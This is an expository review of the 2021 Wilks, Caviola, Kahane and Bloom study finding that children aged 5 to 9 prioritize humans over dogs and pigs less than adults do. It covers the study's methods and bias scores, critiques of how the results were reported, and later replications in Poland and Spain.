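# Do Children Value Animals More Than Adults Do? The 2021 Study by Wilks, Caviola, Kahane and Bloom

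## What was known about children, adults and animals before 2021

Wilks et al. (2021), in *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do*, reported that children aged 5 to 9 are much less inclined than adults to save a human over a dog or a pig. The result was surprising because many philosophers and psychologists think children start out caring about few others and come to care about more as they grow up.

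### The widening circle

That supposition rests on the image of a moral circle, the set of beings whose interests a person thinks matter morally, with those who matter most at the centre. Most adults place family and friends in the middle, strangers and foreigners further out, and animals near the edge. The Australian philosopher Peter Singer made the image famous in *The Expanding Circle* (1981). He argued that human societies had extended their concern from family and tribe to nation and race, and were beginning to extend it to all human beings. In his view, reasoning drove this process, because someone who thinks the matter through comes to see that a stranger's suffering matters as much as a brother's.

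Singer was writing about history. The usual reference for how a single child develops is the American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, who described moral development as a series of stages. According to the summary in *When development constricts our moral circle* (Marshall, Wilks and colleagues, 2025), Kohlberg thought that children and adolescents gradually become able to recognise, through reasoning, that all humans have value in themselves, regardless of social convention. Some behaviour fits this theory. Older children give more stickers to strangers than younger children do, and are readier to give up something of their own to correct an inequality that affects others. But the expansion view has never been the only one, and Marshall and her co-authors themselves think that concern narrows with age in some domains.

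Little of this work was about animals. Kohlberg's theory concerns the value of human beings, and the stickers would have gone to human strangers. But if young children care mainly about those close to them, then by extension dogs and pigs should matter less to a five-year-old than to an adult. Research on group loyalty suggested the same. Children favour their own group by the preschool years, and Wilks et al. note that a basic preference for humans, the largest in-group, should therefore appear early too.

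### Speciesism and the adult preference for humans

The British psychologist Richard Ryder coined the word "speciesism" in 1970, and Peter Singer spread it through *Animal Liberation* (1975), which compared our treatment of animals to racism and sexism. Both men meant it as an accusation, but psychologists use it descriptively to mean giving a being more or less moral weight merely because of its species.

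A person who saves a stranger rather than a dog could have one of several reasons. She may think that humans can reason, plan and speak in ways that dogs cannot, which is a judgment about cognitive capacity, or that humans feel pain and fear more deeply, which is a judgment about sentience. In either case, she would value a dog with a human mind as much as the stranger. Or she may favour the stranger simply for being human, whatever the dog's mental capacities. Only this last attitude is speciesism. Everyday choices cannot show which motive a person has, because nearly all humans differ from nearly all animals in both species and mental capacity.

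Adults were already well known to prioritize humans over animals. The largest demonstration is the Moral Machine experiment, which Edmond Awad and colleagues published in 2018. Visitors to a website saw a self-driving car that could not avoid killing one of two groups, and chose which group it should spare. The site collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Wilks et al. report that the two strongest preferences worldwide were for sparing humans over animals and for sparing the greater number. The preference for humans also appears when nobody's life is at stake. Kahane and Caviola (2022), in *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?*, describe a study in which 140 people divided $100 between a charity for humans and a charity for animals, both supposedly equally good at reducing suffering. On average, they gave $68 to the human charity.

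Researchers needed other methods to work out the reason. Lucius Caviola, a psychologist and one of the two joint first authors of the 2021 paper, had earlier used statistics. In *The moral standing of animals*, Caviola, Everett and Faber (2019) found that people value members of some species less than others even after controlling for their beliefs about intelligence and sentience. This kind of correction is only as accurate as the ratings it uses, so a more direct test is to stipulate that the human and the animal are equal in these respects.

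In *Humans first* (2022), published a year after the study of children, Caviola, Schubert and colleagues tested how people value humans and chimpanzees with equal mental capacities. In their first experiment, 250 American adults read about humans with cognitive impairments and chimpanzees, each at either a lower or a higher level of mental capacity. The text stressed that a human and a chimpanzee at the same level had the same capacities, and that all could suffer equally. Participants then rated the capacities themselves, and the researchers excluded those who still rated the chimpanzee's lower. In each dilemma, two individuals had a fatal disease and there was medicine for only one. A second experiment, with 253 adults, went beyond the realistic range by including chimpanzees with human or superhuman minds.

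| Experiment and dilemma | Favoured the human | Either equally right | Favoured the chimpanzee |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: both at the lower level | 77.2% | 20.4% | 2.4% |
| First: both at the higher level | 78.0% | 18.8% | 3.2% |
| First: chimpanzee more capable | 66.0% | 20.4% | 13.6% |
| Second: human more capable | 85.0% | 13.4% | 1.6% |
| Second: equal capacities | 70.0% | 26.9% | 3.1% |
| Second: chimpanzee more capable | 53.3% | 17.8% | 28.9% |

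Most people chose the human when the human and the animal had equal mental capacity, which is hard to explain without speciesism. But mental capacity also mattered, since support for the human in the second experiment fell from 85% when the human had the greater capacity to 53% when the chimpanzee did. The 53% is not statistically distinguishable from half.

Some philosophers defend the preference for humans without appealing to species alone. They hold that a human with a severe impairment has full moral status because humans typically have advanced minds. Caviola and colleagues also tested this idea, using invented extraterrestrial species whose typical members had either advanced or basic minds, and most participants still put humans first. A sceptic could reply that people never fully believe such descriptions and still credit the human with some finer moral or emotional ability. The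 researchers accept that this is possible but think it unlikely because the instructions were so explicit.

More recent work suggests that how much species matters in moral judgments depends on the kind of harm. Myers, Preston and Sanborn (2025), in *Avoiding Animal Suffering and Preserving Human Lives*, asked 163 British undergraduates to compare seven possible victims two at a time: a person, an orangutan, a dog, a cow, a pigeon, an octopus and an ant. All the students rated how well each victim can think and feel. Some also judged painless killings, while others judged torture without death. The victim's perceived ability to feel predicted judgments about torture, and knowing whether the victim was human did not improve the predictions. It improved them a great deal for killing, because students condemned killing a person more than their beliefs about minds could account for. The difference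 between the two kinds of harm was small, and only one of the victims was human, so these results are not enough to conclude that adults are free of speciesism about pain. But they do suggest that adult speciesism should be strongest when people choose whose life to save, as they did in the Moral Machine and the 2021 study.

### Two earlier studies of children

Much less was known about children. Wilks et al. counted only two studies that had systematically examined how much moral weight children of different ages give animals. Both came largely from the University of Queensland, and Matti Wilks, the other joint first author of the 2021 paper, had worked on each.

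Neldner, Crimston and colleagues (2018), in *The developmental origins of moral concern*, used a game to study children's moral circles. At a science museum, 151 children aged 4 to 10 each sat at a mat printed with three rings. An experimenter showed them 24 pictures one at a time, including family members, a best friend, a sick child, bullies, dolphins, beetles, cats, trees and plates, and asked "how much do you care about" each. Things the child really cared about went in the inner ring, those the child cared about a little in the middle, and those the child did not care about at all in the outer ring. Afterwards each child received six stickers and could leave some for children who might get none.

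Later authors have cited Neldner's study for opposite conclusions. Wilks and colleagues cite it in their 2021 paper as evidence that children care about "an increasingly broad range of entities, including animals" as they grow older. The University of Queensland also described children as becoming more inclusive with age in its press release about the study, *Caring for the sick and casting out villains*. But Marshall and colleagues cite it for the finding that children of about four put more animals at the centre of the circle than older children do, while children of about ten put more people there.

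The data partly support both sides. Averaged over all 24 pictures, concern neither rose nor fell with age, because younger children tended to care a lot or not at all, and these extremes cancelled out. After seeing the data, the team ran a further analysis that separated "not at all" from the other two answers. It showed that older children answered "not at all" less often. Their moral circle was therefore wider, though they cared only moderately about many of the things in it.

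Older children cared more than younger ones about sick children, people in wheelchairs and trees, and less about cats and plates. No other picture showed a significant change with age in the main analysis. Children of all ages cared more about humans than about other living things, but the gap, measured in log-odds, grew from 0.20 among younger children to 0.57 among older ones. On the same scale, the advantage of pets over food animals shrank from 1.75 to 1.00. Neldner and colleagues suggest that children may increasingly learn to regard humans as special and animals as a single "other".

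The second set of results is more relevant to the question of animals. The fall in rejections was measured across all the pictures, including those of plates and bullies, and the main analysis found no animal for which concern clearly rose. But the evidence for narrowing is weaker than the later citation implies. Cats were the only animal for which concern clearly fell, and part of the growing gap between humans and animals reflects rising concern for sick and disabled people. The study's best-supported finding is that concern for animals falls relative to concern for humans between the ages of 4 and 10.

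It is also uncertain how far "care" measures moral concern. The researchers could not rule out that the youngest children had sorted the pictures by what they knew or liked. *I May Not Like You, but I Still Care*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers (Neldner, Wilks and colleagues), concluded that children do distinguish moral concern from other attitudes. The stickers had earlier provided some evidence that "care" measured moral concern, since children who cared more about humans gave more away, although the correlation was weak (0.17 after allowing for age). Concern for other living things did not predict giving, which is unsurprising because the recipients were children.

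Sommer, Nielsen and colleagues (2019), in *Children's perceptions of the moral worth of live agents*, asked more plainly moral questions of children in the same age range, 4 to 10. The children judged how wrong it would be to treat various living beings, robots and objects in certain ways. According to Wilks et al., they thought it equally wrong to physically harm a dog and a child, but worse to give away a child than a dog. Families do give dogs away, and a child who knows this may be describing what families do rather than ranking anyone's importance. The answer about physical harm bears more directly on how children value animals, and it led the 2021 team to predict a weaker preference for humans in children than in adults. In a study by Hussar and Harris, which Marshall and colleagues also discuss, children judged physical attacks on animals to be worse than the same attacks on other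 children, and they tended to explain this by pointing to the animals' vulnerability.

Even so, these answers do not show that children and adults differ. They concern physical harm, and if Myers and colleagues are right, adults also rely less on species when they judge suffering than when they judge killing. To show a difference, someone would have had to ask both groups the same question.

Wilks et al. point out another weakness of separate ratings, which is that a child can place a dog and a stranger together in the inner ring, or call two harms equally wrong, without saying which matters more. A trade-off dilemma requires that choice by presenting a hypothetical case in which saving one individual or group means losing another. Varying the numbers then shows how strong the preference is, because someone who would save one person over one dog might still save two dogs over one person.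 Researchers had been giving adults such dilemmas since at least the early 1990s, but nobody had given children and adults the same direct choices between humans and animals.

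## The 2021 experiments: whom children and adults would save

Wilks et al. gave children and adults the same choices in a story about two sinking boats. One boat carries humans and the other carries dogs or pigs. None of the passengers can swim, and the participant can save only one boat. Participants can also answer "can't decide". In these rescue choices, the passengers on the other boat drown, but the participant does not kill them or use them to save anyone else. Many people think killing is worse than letting someone die, so in a dilemma about killing, a participant might refuse to act whatever she thought of the victims. Her answer about the boats depends more directly on whose lives she thinks are most worth saving.

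### Procedure and participants

Each child first practised by choosing between a boat with one bike and a boat with ten pens. A research assistant then explained the choice ("You will save one bike, but you won't save 10 pens"), and the child could change the answer as often as they liked.

Each child then made eighteen choices on an iPad, in random order. Seven were between humans and dogs: one human or 1, 2, 10 or 100 dogs, and one dog or 2, 10 or 100 humans. Another seven were the same but with pigs instead of dogs. The remaining four were controls: one human or ten humans, one human or ten worms, one human or ten plates, and one dog or one pig. The researchers used the word "person" throughout because they thought children would find it easier than "human".

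The researchers picked dogs because people value them highly, which makes them a hard test of any preference for humans. Pigs resemble dogs in size, behaviour and intelligence, but Americans class them as food. After making their choices, participants rated how smart a human, a dog and a pig are, and how much each can feel physical pain and feel sad and scared, on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 4 ("a lot"). The researchers averaged the answers about pain and negative emotions into one rating of sentience.

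Study 2 used the same boats as Study 1 but introduced a character called Mr. X, "who always does the right thing", and asked participants which boat he would save. A child might save a dog because she likes dogs, while knowing that she ought to save the person. Asking about Mr. X was meant to bring out what she thinks is right. Unlike Study 1, Study 2 did not ask participants to rate minds.

| | Recruited | Analysed | Average age |
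|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, children aged 5 to 9 | 249 | 207 | 7.7 |
| Study 1, adults | 224 | 222 | 37.2 |
| Study 2, children aged 7 to 9 | 83 | 61 | 7.9 |
| Study 2, adults | 66 | 64 | 35 |

The 622 participants reported in the paper's abstract include everyone recruited, but the results are based on 554 of them. Of the 42 children dropped from Study 1, 28 had failed both the plates question and the worms question. The team met the children in a laboratory, a museum, schools, parks and festivals, and recruited the adults through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

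The team preregistered both studies, recording its plans in advance. It expected adults to save humans even when many more animals were at stake, and children to do so less often. It also expected both groups to favour humans more strongly over pigs than over dogs, and children to favour humans more strongly with age between 5 and 9.

### How the bias score works

The researchers gave each participant two bias scores, one for dogs and one for pigs, each summarising seven answers. Each choice is worth log2(2x) points, where x is the size of the larger group, so it is worth 1 point when x is 1, 2 points when x is 2, 4.32 when x is 10 and 7.64 when x is 100. The logarithm gives choices with large numbers more weight while keeping them from dominating the score.

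| Choice | Save the human side | Can't decide | Save the animal side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 human or 100 animals | 7.64 | 3.82 | 0 |
| 1 human or 10 animals | 4.32 | 2.16 | 0 |
| 1 human or 2 animals | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 human or 1 animal | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 humans or 1 animal | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| 10 humans or 1 animal | 0 | −2.16 | −4.32 |
| 100 humans or 1 animal | 0 | −3.82 | −7.64 |

Saving the larger group does not change a participant's score. Participants gain points for saving an outnumbered human and lose points for saving an outnumbered animal. Someone who always saves humans therefore scores 1 + 2 + 4.32 + 7.64 = 14.96, and someone who always saves animals scores −14.96.

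Wilks et al. interpret a score of zero as giving humans and animals the same moral status. But a child can reach zero in several ways. If she always saves the larger group, six of her answers score zero and the seventh changes her total by at most one point. If she answers "can't decide" every time, her positive and negative points cancel out. Answering at random also gives zero on average. A group can also average zero with no impartial children in it, if those who favour humans balance those who favour dogs. Interpreting the average therefore also requires looking at the spread of the scores and the individual choices.

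### What children and adults chose

The clearest individual choices in Study 1 are those between one human and one animal.

| Choice | Saved the human | Saved the animal | Could not decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human or dog, children | 35% | 28% | 37% |
| Human or dog, adults | 85% | 8% | 7% |
| Human or pig, children | 57% | 18% | 25% |
| Human or pig, adults | 93% | 3% | 4% |

When the other boat held a dog, the largest group of children (37%) could not decide, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Children Are More Likely to Prioritize the Needs of Animals*. Some of them may have thought the two lives equally valuable, and others may just have hated the question. Caviola, Wilks and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Becoming Speciesist* that children may tend to treat the two sides of such dilemmas evenly, whatever is on the boats. But indecision cannot fully explain the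 difference between children and adults, because among participants who did choose, 56% of children saved the human over the dog, compared with 91% of adults. When the choice was between a human and a pig, 76% of children and 97% of adults saved the human.

With 100 dogs on the other boat, 71% of children saved the dogs and 61% of adults saved the human. The adult figure does not fit the abstract, where Wilks et al. write that "almost all adults" chose one human over even 100 dogs or pigs. Young (2021), in *Children are much less likely than adults to prioritise human over animal*, a report for the British Psychological Society, noted that nearly 40% of adults did not save the human. "Almost all" is a fair description of adults choosing between one human and one pig, and a tolerable one for one human and one dog, but with 100 dogs it should be "most". The difference between the age groups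 is still large in that case.

The bias scores show the same pattern in both studies. The number in brackets is the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around the average.

| | Humans over dogs | Humans over pigs |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1, children | 0.24 (6.66) | 4.58 (6.41) |
| Study 1, adults | 9.89 (7.47) | 12.30 (5.43) |
| Study 2, children | 1.74 (6.16) | 5.15 (5.65) |
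| Study 2, adults | 10.66 (6.47) | 12.02 (5.10) |

In Study 1, the children's average score for dogs did not differ significantly from zero. The standard deviation was 6.66, which is too large for nearly every child to have been impartial. If half the children had always saved humans and the other half had always saved dogs, it would have been about 15. The children evidently disagreed with one another, and many would change sides depending on how many humans and dogs were at stake.

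A child who saves the human over one or two pigs, but otherwise saves the larger group, scores 3. One who saves the human until there are 100 pigs scores 7.32. The children's average of 4.58 for pigs falls between these scores, which is consistent with the abstract's report that most children preferred ten pigs to one human.

The difference between children and adults is very large by the usual standards of psychology. In Study 1, the two groups' average scores for dogs differ by 9.65 points, or about 1.4 standard deviations. Wilks et al. report a partial eta squared for the overall effect of age group of .36 in Study 1 and .37 in Study 2, so age group accounts for more than a third of the variation in scores once the other effects in the analysis are set aside.

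Both groups favoured humans more strongly over pigs than over dogs, as predicted. In Study 1 the gap between pigs and dogs was larger among children, but this may only be because many adults were close to the maximum score for both. For Study 2 the paper contradicts itself on this point, reporting "no interaction" and then a statistically significant one (p = .04).

Summaries of the study tend to misreport or omit the pig results. *Reasoning to Justify Eating Animals Varies With Age*, a later paper on how people defend eating meat, describes the children as "just as likely to save the lives of humans, dogs, and pigs", but three times as many children saved the human as saved the pig. Wilks et al. write in a short statement for general readers that children "lacked this prohuman bias", which is true only of dogs, and only in Study 1. When children judged for Mr. X, their average for dogs was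 slightly but significantly above zero (p = .03).

The children favoured humans slightly more in Study 2, for uncertain reasons. Wilks et al. mention that they may have thought Mr. X ought to be a little more partial to humans than they were, or may have guessed what adults would want him to do. With only 61 children, they add, the difference could also be due to chance. More importantly, the gap between children and adults was almost unchanged when participants were asked about the right thing to do, so the children in Study 1 were not simply favouring dogs while knowing it was wrong.

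### Do children just pick the bigger number?

Twelve of the fourteen choices between humans and animals had a larger group on one side. A child who did not follow the story, or who was drawn to large numbers, could have pointed to the larger group each time. That child would have scored about zero, which is also the children's average for dogs. If many children did this, the study would have measured how children respond to numbers rather than how they value animals.

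The plates and worms questions were meant to identify such children. The analysis already excluded those who failed both, but a comparison of the sample sizes suggests that another 38 of the 207 had failed one. The main findings stayed the same when Wilks et al. repeated the analysis without these 38, and also when they excluded the children who seemed to be choosing by number alone, for example by saving ten plates over one human.

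The choices between one human and one animal are better evidence, because neither side is larger. Children were still less likely than adults to save the human, by 50 percentage points when the animal was a dog and 36 when it was a pig. A child who looks only at numbers would treat 100 pigs like 100 dogs, so both her bias scores should be close to zero, but the children's average score for pigs was well above zero.

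An interest in numbers is not a sign of confusion either. In *The contact principle and utilitarian moral judgments in young children*, most children aged 3 to 5 approved of hurting one person to save five others, but not of the reverse, and their answers closely resembled those of adults. A child who saves one person over ten plates, and ten dogs over one person, may be counting lives, which is a moral position that presupposes a dog's life is worth something close to a human's.

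Later evidence from Spain is mixed. Caviola, Wilks and colleagues asked 94 children and 91 adults there to choose between saving one very clever individual and five less clever ones of the same species. Adults reliably saved the five, whether they were humans or monkeys, but children did not. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that large numbers attract children more than adults, although the five were also less clever. When the choice was between one human and five monkeys, children and adults did not differ to a statistically significant degree in any of four versions. Caviola and colleagues find this result difficult to interpret because species, intelligence and number all varied at once.

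The objection therefore does not explain the main result. But it is a reason to trust the one-against-one choices more than the bias score, to which they contribute only 1 of the 14.96 possible points.

### Minds, age and dogs

In Study 1, children and adults both rated humans above dogs, and dogs above pigs, in intelligence and sentience, and the two age groups saw similar gaps between the species. These beliefs therefore cannot easily explain why children and adults chose so differently. Within each group, participants who saw a wider gap in intelligence between humans and animals favoured humans more, but the perceived gap in sentience did not significantly predict their choices. Adults could still attach more importance to intelligence than children do, which later experiments tested but the 2021 experiments could not.

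The prediction about age failed. Among the children in Study 1, the correlation between age and bias score was .12 for dogs and .04 for pigs, and neither was statistically significant. The correlation for dogs was close to significant (p = .07), so bias may rise slightly between 5 and 9, but age would account for less than 2% of the variation in children's scores. Study 2 also found no trend, but it is a weak test because it covered only ages 7 to 9. Very little of the difference between children and adults seems to develop between 5 and 9.

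In Study 1, children who regularly spent time with dogs averaged −2.26 for dogs, slightly favouring dogs over humans, while other children averaged 2.40. They also favoured humans less over pigs (3.02 against 5.95). The difference for dogs was almost as large in Study 2 (0.78 against 4.25), but it was not statistically significant (p = .07), with only about 20 children in the group without dogs. Wilks et al. called this result marginally significant in the accepted manuscript, but in the published version they write that the children with dogs did not have a lower bias. Study 2 showed no link between time spent with dogs and how much children favoured humans over pigs. The link therefore seems likely for dogs but doubtful for pigs.

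The published discussion also refers to the "strong impact" of exposure to dogs, but a correlation cannot establish an impact. Families fond of animals are more likely to get a dog, and their children might have valued animals anyway. Nor can dogs account for the difference between children and adults. In Study 1, 69% of the adults had regular contact with dogs, compared with 45% of the children, so if contact makes people favour humans less, it should have narrowed the gap. Children without dogs still favoured humans far less than adults who had them.

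### Limits of the design and the authors' conclusion

The children answered in person, with an adult researcher beside them, and the adults answered alone online. People may answer differently when someone is watching, and nobody knows whether this would make a child more or less likely to choose a person over a dog. The two groups also came from different sources. The adults came from a website for paid tasks, whose users are not a cross-section of American adults, and more than half of the adults in each study had no religious affiliation. Most participants who gave their ethnicity were white. The sample was also mainly English speakers from urban areas, and children who grow up on farms, for instance, might choose differently.

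The passengers on the boats had no names, ages or histories. Wilks et al. suspect that many children would save their mother over any number of animals, and that many adults would save a puppy over ten serial killers. They also think that children might have favoured humans more if the humans had been children. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026) have since shown in *Who would you save?* that such details matter. They asked 253 children aged 5 to 10, and their mothers, to choose between two people who differed in age and sex. Even the youngest children did not treat all human lives as equal, and older children increasingly favoured younger people. How strongly participants preferred the younger person also depended on whether they were asked whom to save or whom to leave behind. A child in the 2021 study who pictured the "person" as an elderly stranger may have been answering a different question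 from one who pictured a classmate.

All the choices were also hypothetical, and Marshall and colleagues note that both children and adults often fail to act on their moral judgments. The experiments covered only two animal species, dogs and pigs, and Wilks et al. expect that people might respond differently to animals that are smaller, more frightening or more like humans.

Wilks et al. draw a more careful conclusion than the one in the statement for general readers. They call their results "initial evidence" that children prioritize humans over animals less than adults do. They do not know whether the children's weak preference for humans is speciesism or comes from a belief that humans have more sophisticated minds or happier lives. They think young children may already have a general bias towards humans. The much stronger adult view may be "socially acquired and, thus, potentially malleable",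 and they suggest that people acquire it in adolescence, an age group that neither study included.

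## Reception and repeat studies, 2021 to 2025

The first accounts for general readers mostly accepted the authors' view that people learn to value humans so far above animals. The Association for Psychological Science wrote that culture may condition us to see humans as morally superior. It quoted the authors' argument that a learned preference would explain why some cultures eat dogs while others consider cows sacred. Young was more cautious, noting that the participants hardly represent the world's population. In June 2021 Wilks gave an interview about the paper to the podcast Many Minds (2021), whose programme notes mention a lively Reddit discussion of the boat dilemmas.

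Open disagreement was rare. Hal Herzog, a psychologist who studies how people relate to animals, agreed that socialization explains part of the difference, but argued in *Why Do Children Prefer to Save Dogs Over People?* (2021) that adults also reason better than children. He used the psychologist Joshua Greene's comparison of moral judgment to a camera with an automatic and a manual mode. In this account, young children mostly rely on quick, emotional judgments, while adults can also stop and weigh a person's life against a dog's.

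Herzog cited an experiment in which Caviola and Valerio Capraro asked adults to choose between a human and a very bright chimpanzee. Adults told to rely on logic favoured the human more than those told to trust their feelings. Herzog added that even the animal rights philosopher Tom Regan thought it would not be wrong to throw a million dogs out of a lifeboat to save four people. Wilks replied by email that there is a coherent case for often putting humans first, but that the degree to which people do so is harder to defend. The email appears in the copy of the essay on the pet website Kinship.

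The 2021 data cannot settle this dispute. If better reasoning made people favour humans, the preference should grow as children get older, but it barely grew between ages 5 and 9. However, Herzog places the jump in abstract thinking at 11 or 12, and the study included no children that old.

Philosophers have also used the result. Jaquet (2025), in *Ours Is a Speciesist World, Really*, cites the 2021 paper among psychological studies as evidence that most people are speciesist. The paper is weak support for this, because Wilks et al. could not tell whether participants favoured humans for their species or for their minds. Jaquet mainly responds to philosophers who deny that most people are speciesist, including Travis Timmerman. Timmerman defines a speciesist as someone who believes that all humans have a higher moral status than all other animals, and argues that people who seem to believe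 this would stop once they saw what it implies. Jaquet replies that prejudice does not require such a belief, since a racist may treat black people worse without ever having thought about moral status. The definition matters for research on children because few seven-year-olds have a view about moral status, so hardly any of them could be speciesists by Timmerman's definition, however they chose between the boats.

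The psychologists Henseler Kozachenko and Piazza (2021), in *How children and adults value different animal lives*, note that the study by Wilks and colleagues compared humans with animals and did not directly address how children value one animal against another. According to The Vegan Society's *Is speciesism inevitable?*, an essay by a psychologist, children share many adult biases, preferring cute animals to less cute ones and mammals to other animals.

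### The Polish study

A psychologist at the University of Silesia and four colleagues, including Wilks and Caviola, published a repeat of the experiments online in January 2024. They tested children aged 6 to 9 from towns in southern Poland and analysed answers from 170 of them and from 178 Polish adults who took part online.

Each child stood at a table with two toy railway tracks, one with LEGO humans at the end and the other with LEGO dogs or chimpanzees, and pointed to where a runaway train should go. This is a version of the trolley dilemma, which philosophers use to ask when it is acceptable to harm some to save others. The team chose it to see whether the 2021 result would also hold for harming. The task differed less from the 2021 study than it might seem, because the script did not specify which track the train would take if the child did nothing. After each choice, the researcher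 also told the child whom they would save and whom they would not, much as in the story about the boats.

The team scored the answers as in 2021, except that the largest group had 50 members because 100 LEGO figures would not fit. The highest possible bias score was therefore 13.96. Standard deviations are in brackets.

| | Children | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| Saved one human over one dog | 58% | 83% |
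| Saved one human over one chimpanzee | 72% | 89% |
| Bias score, humans over dogs | 2.18 (6.42) | 7.34 (7.81) |
| Bias score, humans over chimpanzees | 4.38 (6.42) | 8.01 (6.93) |

Children again favoured humans less than adults did, for both animals. The team also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well the new data fit an effect like the American one with how well they fit no effect. It was more than 10^18 in favour of the American effect.

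The gap between the age groups was nevertheless much smaller than in the United States. Partial eta squared for age group was .12, against .36 in the first American study. For dogs, Polish adults averaged 53% of the maximum score, compared with 66% for American adults, and Polish children averaged 16%, compared with 2% for American children. One reason may be that the Polish adults were younger, with an average age of 26 against 37 in the American study. Older Polish adults favoured humans more, so an older sample would probably have shown a wider gap.

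Unlike the American children in Study 1, Polish children clearly favoured humans over dogs on average. The team suggests that children in Poland may have a stronger preference for humans, but the two groups differed little when choosing between one human and one dog. Among the American children who made a choice, 56% saved the human, compared with 58% in Poland. The higher Polish bias score must come mostly from the choices with larger groups.

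In the United States, 37% of children could not decide between a human and a dog, but only one Polish child ever gave that answer, and the team dropped that child from the analysis. Children pointing at a toy track in front of an adult may feel that they have to pick a side. The team gave the adults no "can't decide" option, but the difference between children and adults remained in a further study of adults that included it.

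The researchers had expected participants to value chimpanzees more than dogs, since chimpanzees are more intelligent and more closely related to humans. Instead, both children and adults valued dogs more. The team mentions familiarity, beauty and the long shared history of humans and dogs as possible reasons.

Participants also rated minds on the same four-point scale as in 2021. American children and adults had seen similar gaps between humans and animals, but Polish children saw a wider gap in sentience than Polish adults did, both between humans and dogs (0.36 points against 0.24) and between humans and chimpanzees (0.65 against 0.22). If these beliefs determined whom people save, Polish children should have favoured humans more than Polish adults did.

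Beliefs about intelligence could explain the difference between children and adults only for dogs. Adults saw a wider gap in intelligence between humans and dogs than children did (0.88 against 0.43), but a narrower one between humans and chimpanzees (0.55 against 0.75). Polish children therefore placed chimpanzees further below humans in both intelligence and sentience than adults did, but were more willing than adults to save them. This is better evidence than the American ratings that the difference does not come from beliefs about animal minds.

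In a separate task, participants could give a snack to a human, a dog or a chimpanzee, all of whom love it.

| | Human | Dog | Chimpanzee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 16% | 71% | 13% |
| Adults | 29% | 61% | 10% |

Children were more likely than adults to choose an animal, which the team presents as the first evidence that children also value animals more when handing out benefits. But adults gave the snack to the dog twice as often as to the human, though 83% of them would have saved the human's life over the dog's. The snack choice evidently does not measure whose interests people think matter more. People often feed dogs and seldom feed strangers. The researchers themselves suggest that children may have thought the animals less able to get their own food, or may see feeding an animal as a kind of play.

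### Is the preference learned, and is it universal?

The Polish team concludes that its results are new evidence that speciesism is "acquired (not innate) and culturally universal". Neither claim follows from the data. The youngest child was six and the children already favoured humans on average, so the study cannot show whether they had learned to do so or always had. Marshall and colleagues write that strong claims about where moral concern begins would require research with infants. An innate tendency can also appear late, as puberty does. And because the study compared children with adults at one point in time, part of the difference could be generational. Today's adults may have favoured humans more as children than today's children do.

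The claim of universality rests on two Western countries. The team had reasons to expect more speciesism in Poland, where about 85% of people are Catholic and some religious teaching presents animals as resources for human use. Yet the Polish adults favoured humans over dogs less than the American adults had, though the different methods and ages make the comparison uncertain. Wilks, Caviola, Kahane and Bloom had also expected culture to matter, suggesting in 2021 that strong speciesism might be less common where more people are vegetarian and adolescents have more positive contact with animals. A study in such a place would test the social learning explanation far better than another Western sample. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a study or a failed repeat. Wilks and Caviola took part in both the Polish study and the later Spanish one, so a fully independent team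 still needs to test the result.

The nearest evidence from elsewhere concerns beliefs about minds. In *Children and adults across 15 countries believe in human uniqueness of mind*, Neldner, Maurits and colleagues (2026) interviewed 1,025 children and adolescents aged 4 to 17 and 190 adults in 33 communities, including communities in China, India, Namibia, Peru and Syria. Most participants said that animals have thoughts and feelings, but in every society they denied that animals think as humans do. This belief appeared early and stayed stable with age. Opinions about whether animals have human-like feelings varied more between cultures. Participants did not have to choose whom to save, so the study does not show whether children outside the West value animals more than adults do. But if the belief that human thought is special hardly changes with age, it is unlikely to explain why adults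 favour humans more.

### Separating species from intelligence

The difference between children and adults could still come from the weight adults give to intelligence rather than species. In *Becoming Speciesist*, Caviola and colleagues separated the two with a story in which a magical snowfall long ago made some people and monkeys much cleverer and others much less clever, and their descendants inherited the change. Only the clever ones can speak, solve difficult puzzles and plan for the future. The researchers told participants that a clever monkey is exactly as smart as a clever person, that everyone in the story can feel pain and emotions equally, and that all can survive on their own. They excluded anyone who got a comprehension question wrong twice.

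Participants then chose between sinking boats, as in 2021. The sample included 58 children and 64 adults in the United States, and 94 children and 91 adults in Spain. All the children were aged 6 to 10. The experiments tested three hypotheses:

- **Late speciesism:** children value intelligence as much as adults do but care less about species. They should therefore favour the human less than adults do even when the person and the monkey are equally clever.
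- **Late valuing of higher cognitive capacity:** children are as speciesist as adults but care less about intelligence. Children and adults should then choose alike when the person and the monkey are equally clever.
- **Early valuing of lower cognitive capacity:** children give more weight to less capable beings, perhaps because they seem vulnerable. Making the monkey cleverer should then make children less willing to save it.

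In the table, −1 would mean that everyone saved the person, and 1 that everyone saved the monkey. "Can't decide" counts as 0.

| Person or monkey | US adults | US children | Spanish adults | Spanish children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clever person, less clever monkey | −0.77 | 0.12 | −0.71 | −0.27 |
| Both clever | −0.62 | −0.14 | −0.60 | −0.18 |
| Both less clever | −0.58 | 0.03 | −0.56 | −0.22 |
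| Less clever person, clever monkey | −0.16 | 0.05 | −0.16 | 0.19 |
| Clever person, super smart monkey | −0.20 | 0.41 | −0.09 | 0.45 |

The two equal pairs test speciesism directly. Adults in both countries strongly favoured the person, while children favoured the person much less or not at all. This supports the view that speciesism develops late and contradicts the idea that children differ from adults only in how they value intelligence.

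Comparing the rows shows roughly how much intelligence contributes to the gap between adults and children. In the United States, the gap was 0.89 in the realistic case of a clever person and a less clever monkey. For the equal pairs it was 0.48 and 0.61, so more than half of the gap remained. In Spain, the gap was 0.44 in the realistic case and 0.42 and 0.34 for the equal pairs, so intelligence made little difference. American children may therefore be less speciesist than American adults and also give less weight to intelligence.

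Vulnerability explains little of the children's choices. Spanish children were more willing to save a monkey over a less clever person when the monkey was clever, and both Spanish and American children tended to save a super smart monkey that was cleverer than any human. American children favoured a monkey over a clever person slightly more when the monkey was less clever, but the difference was not statistically significant.

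The equal pairs are also a problem for Herzog's explanation. A thoughtful adult might justify saving a human by saying that humans are more self-aware and have plans for the future, but this reason hardly applies when the monkey thinks and plans as well as a person. Adults could still have had other reasons, such as the grief of the person's family.

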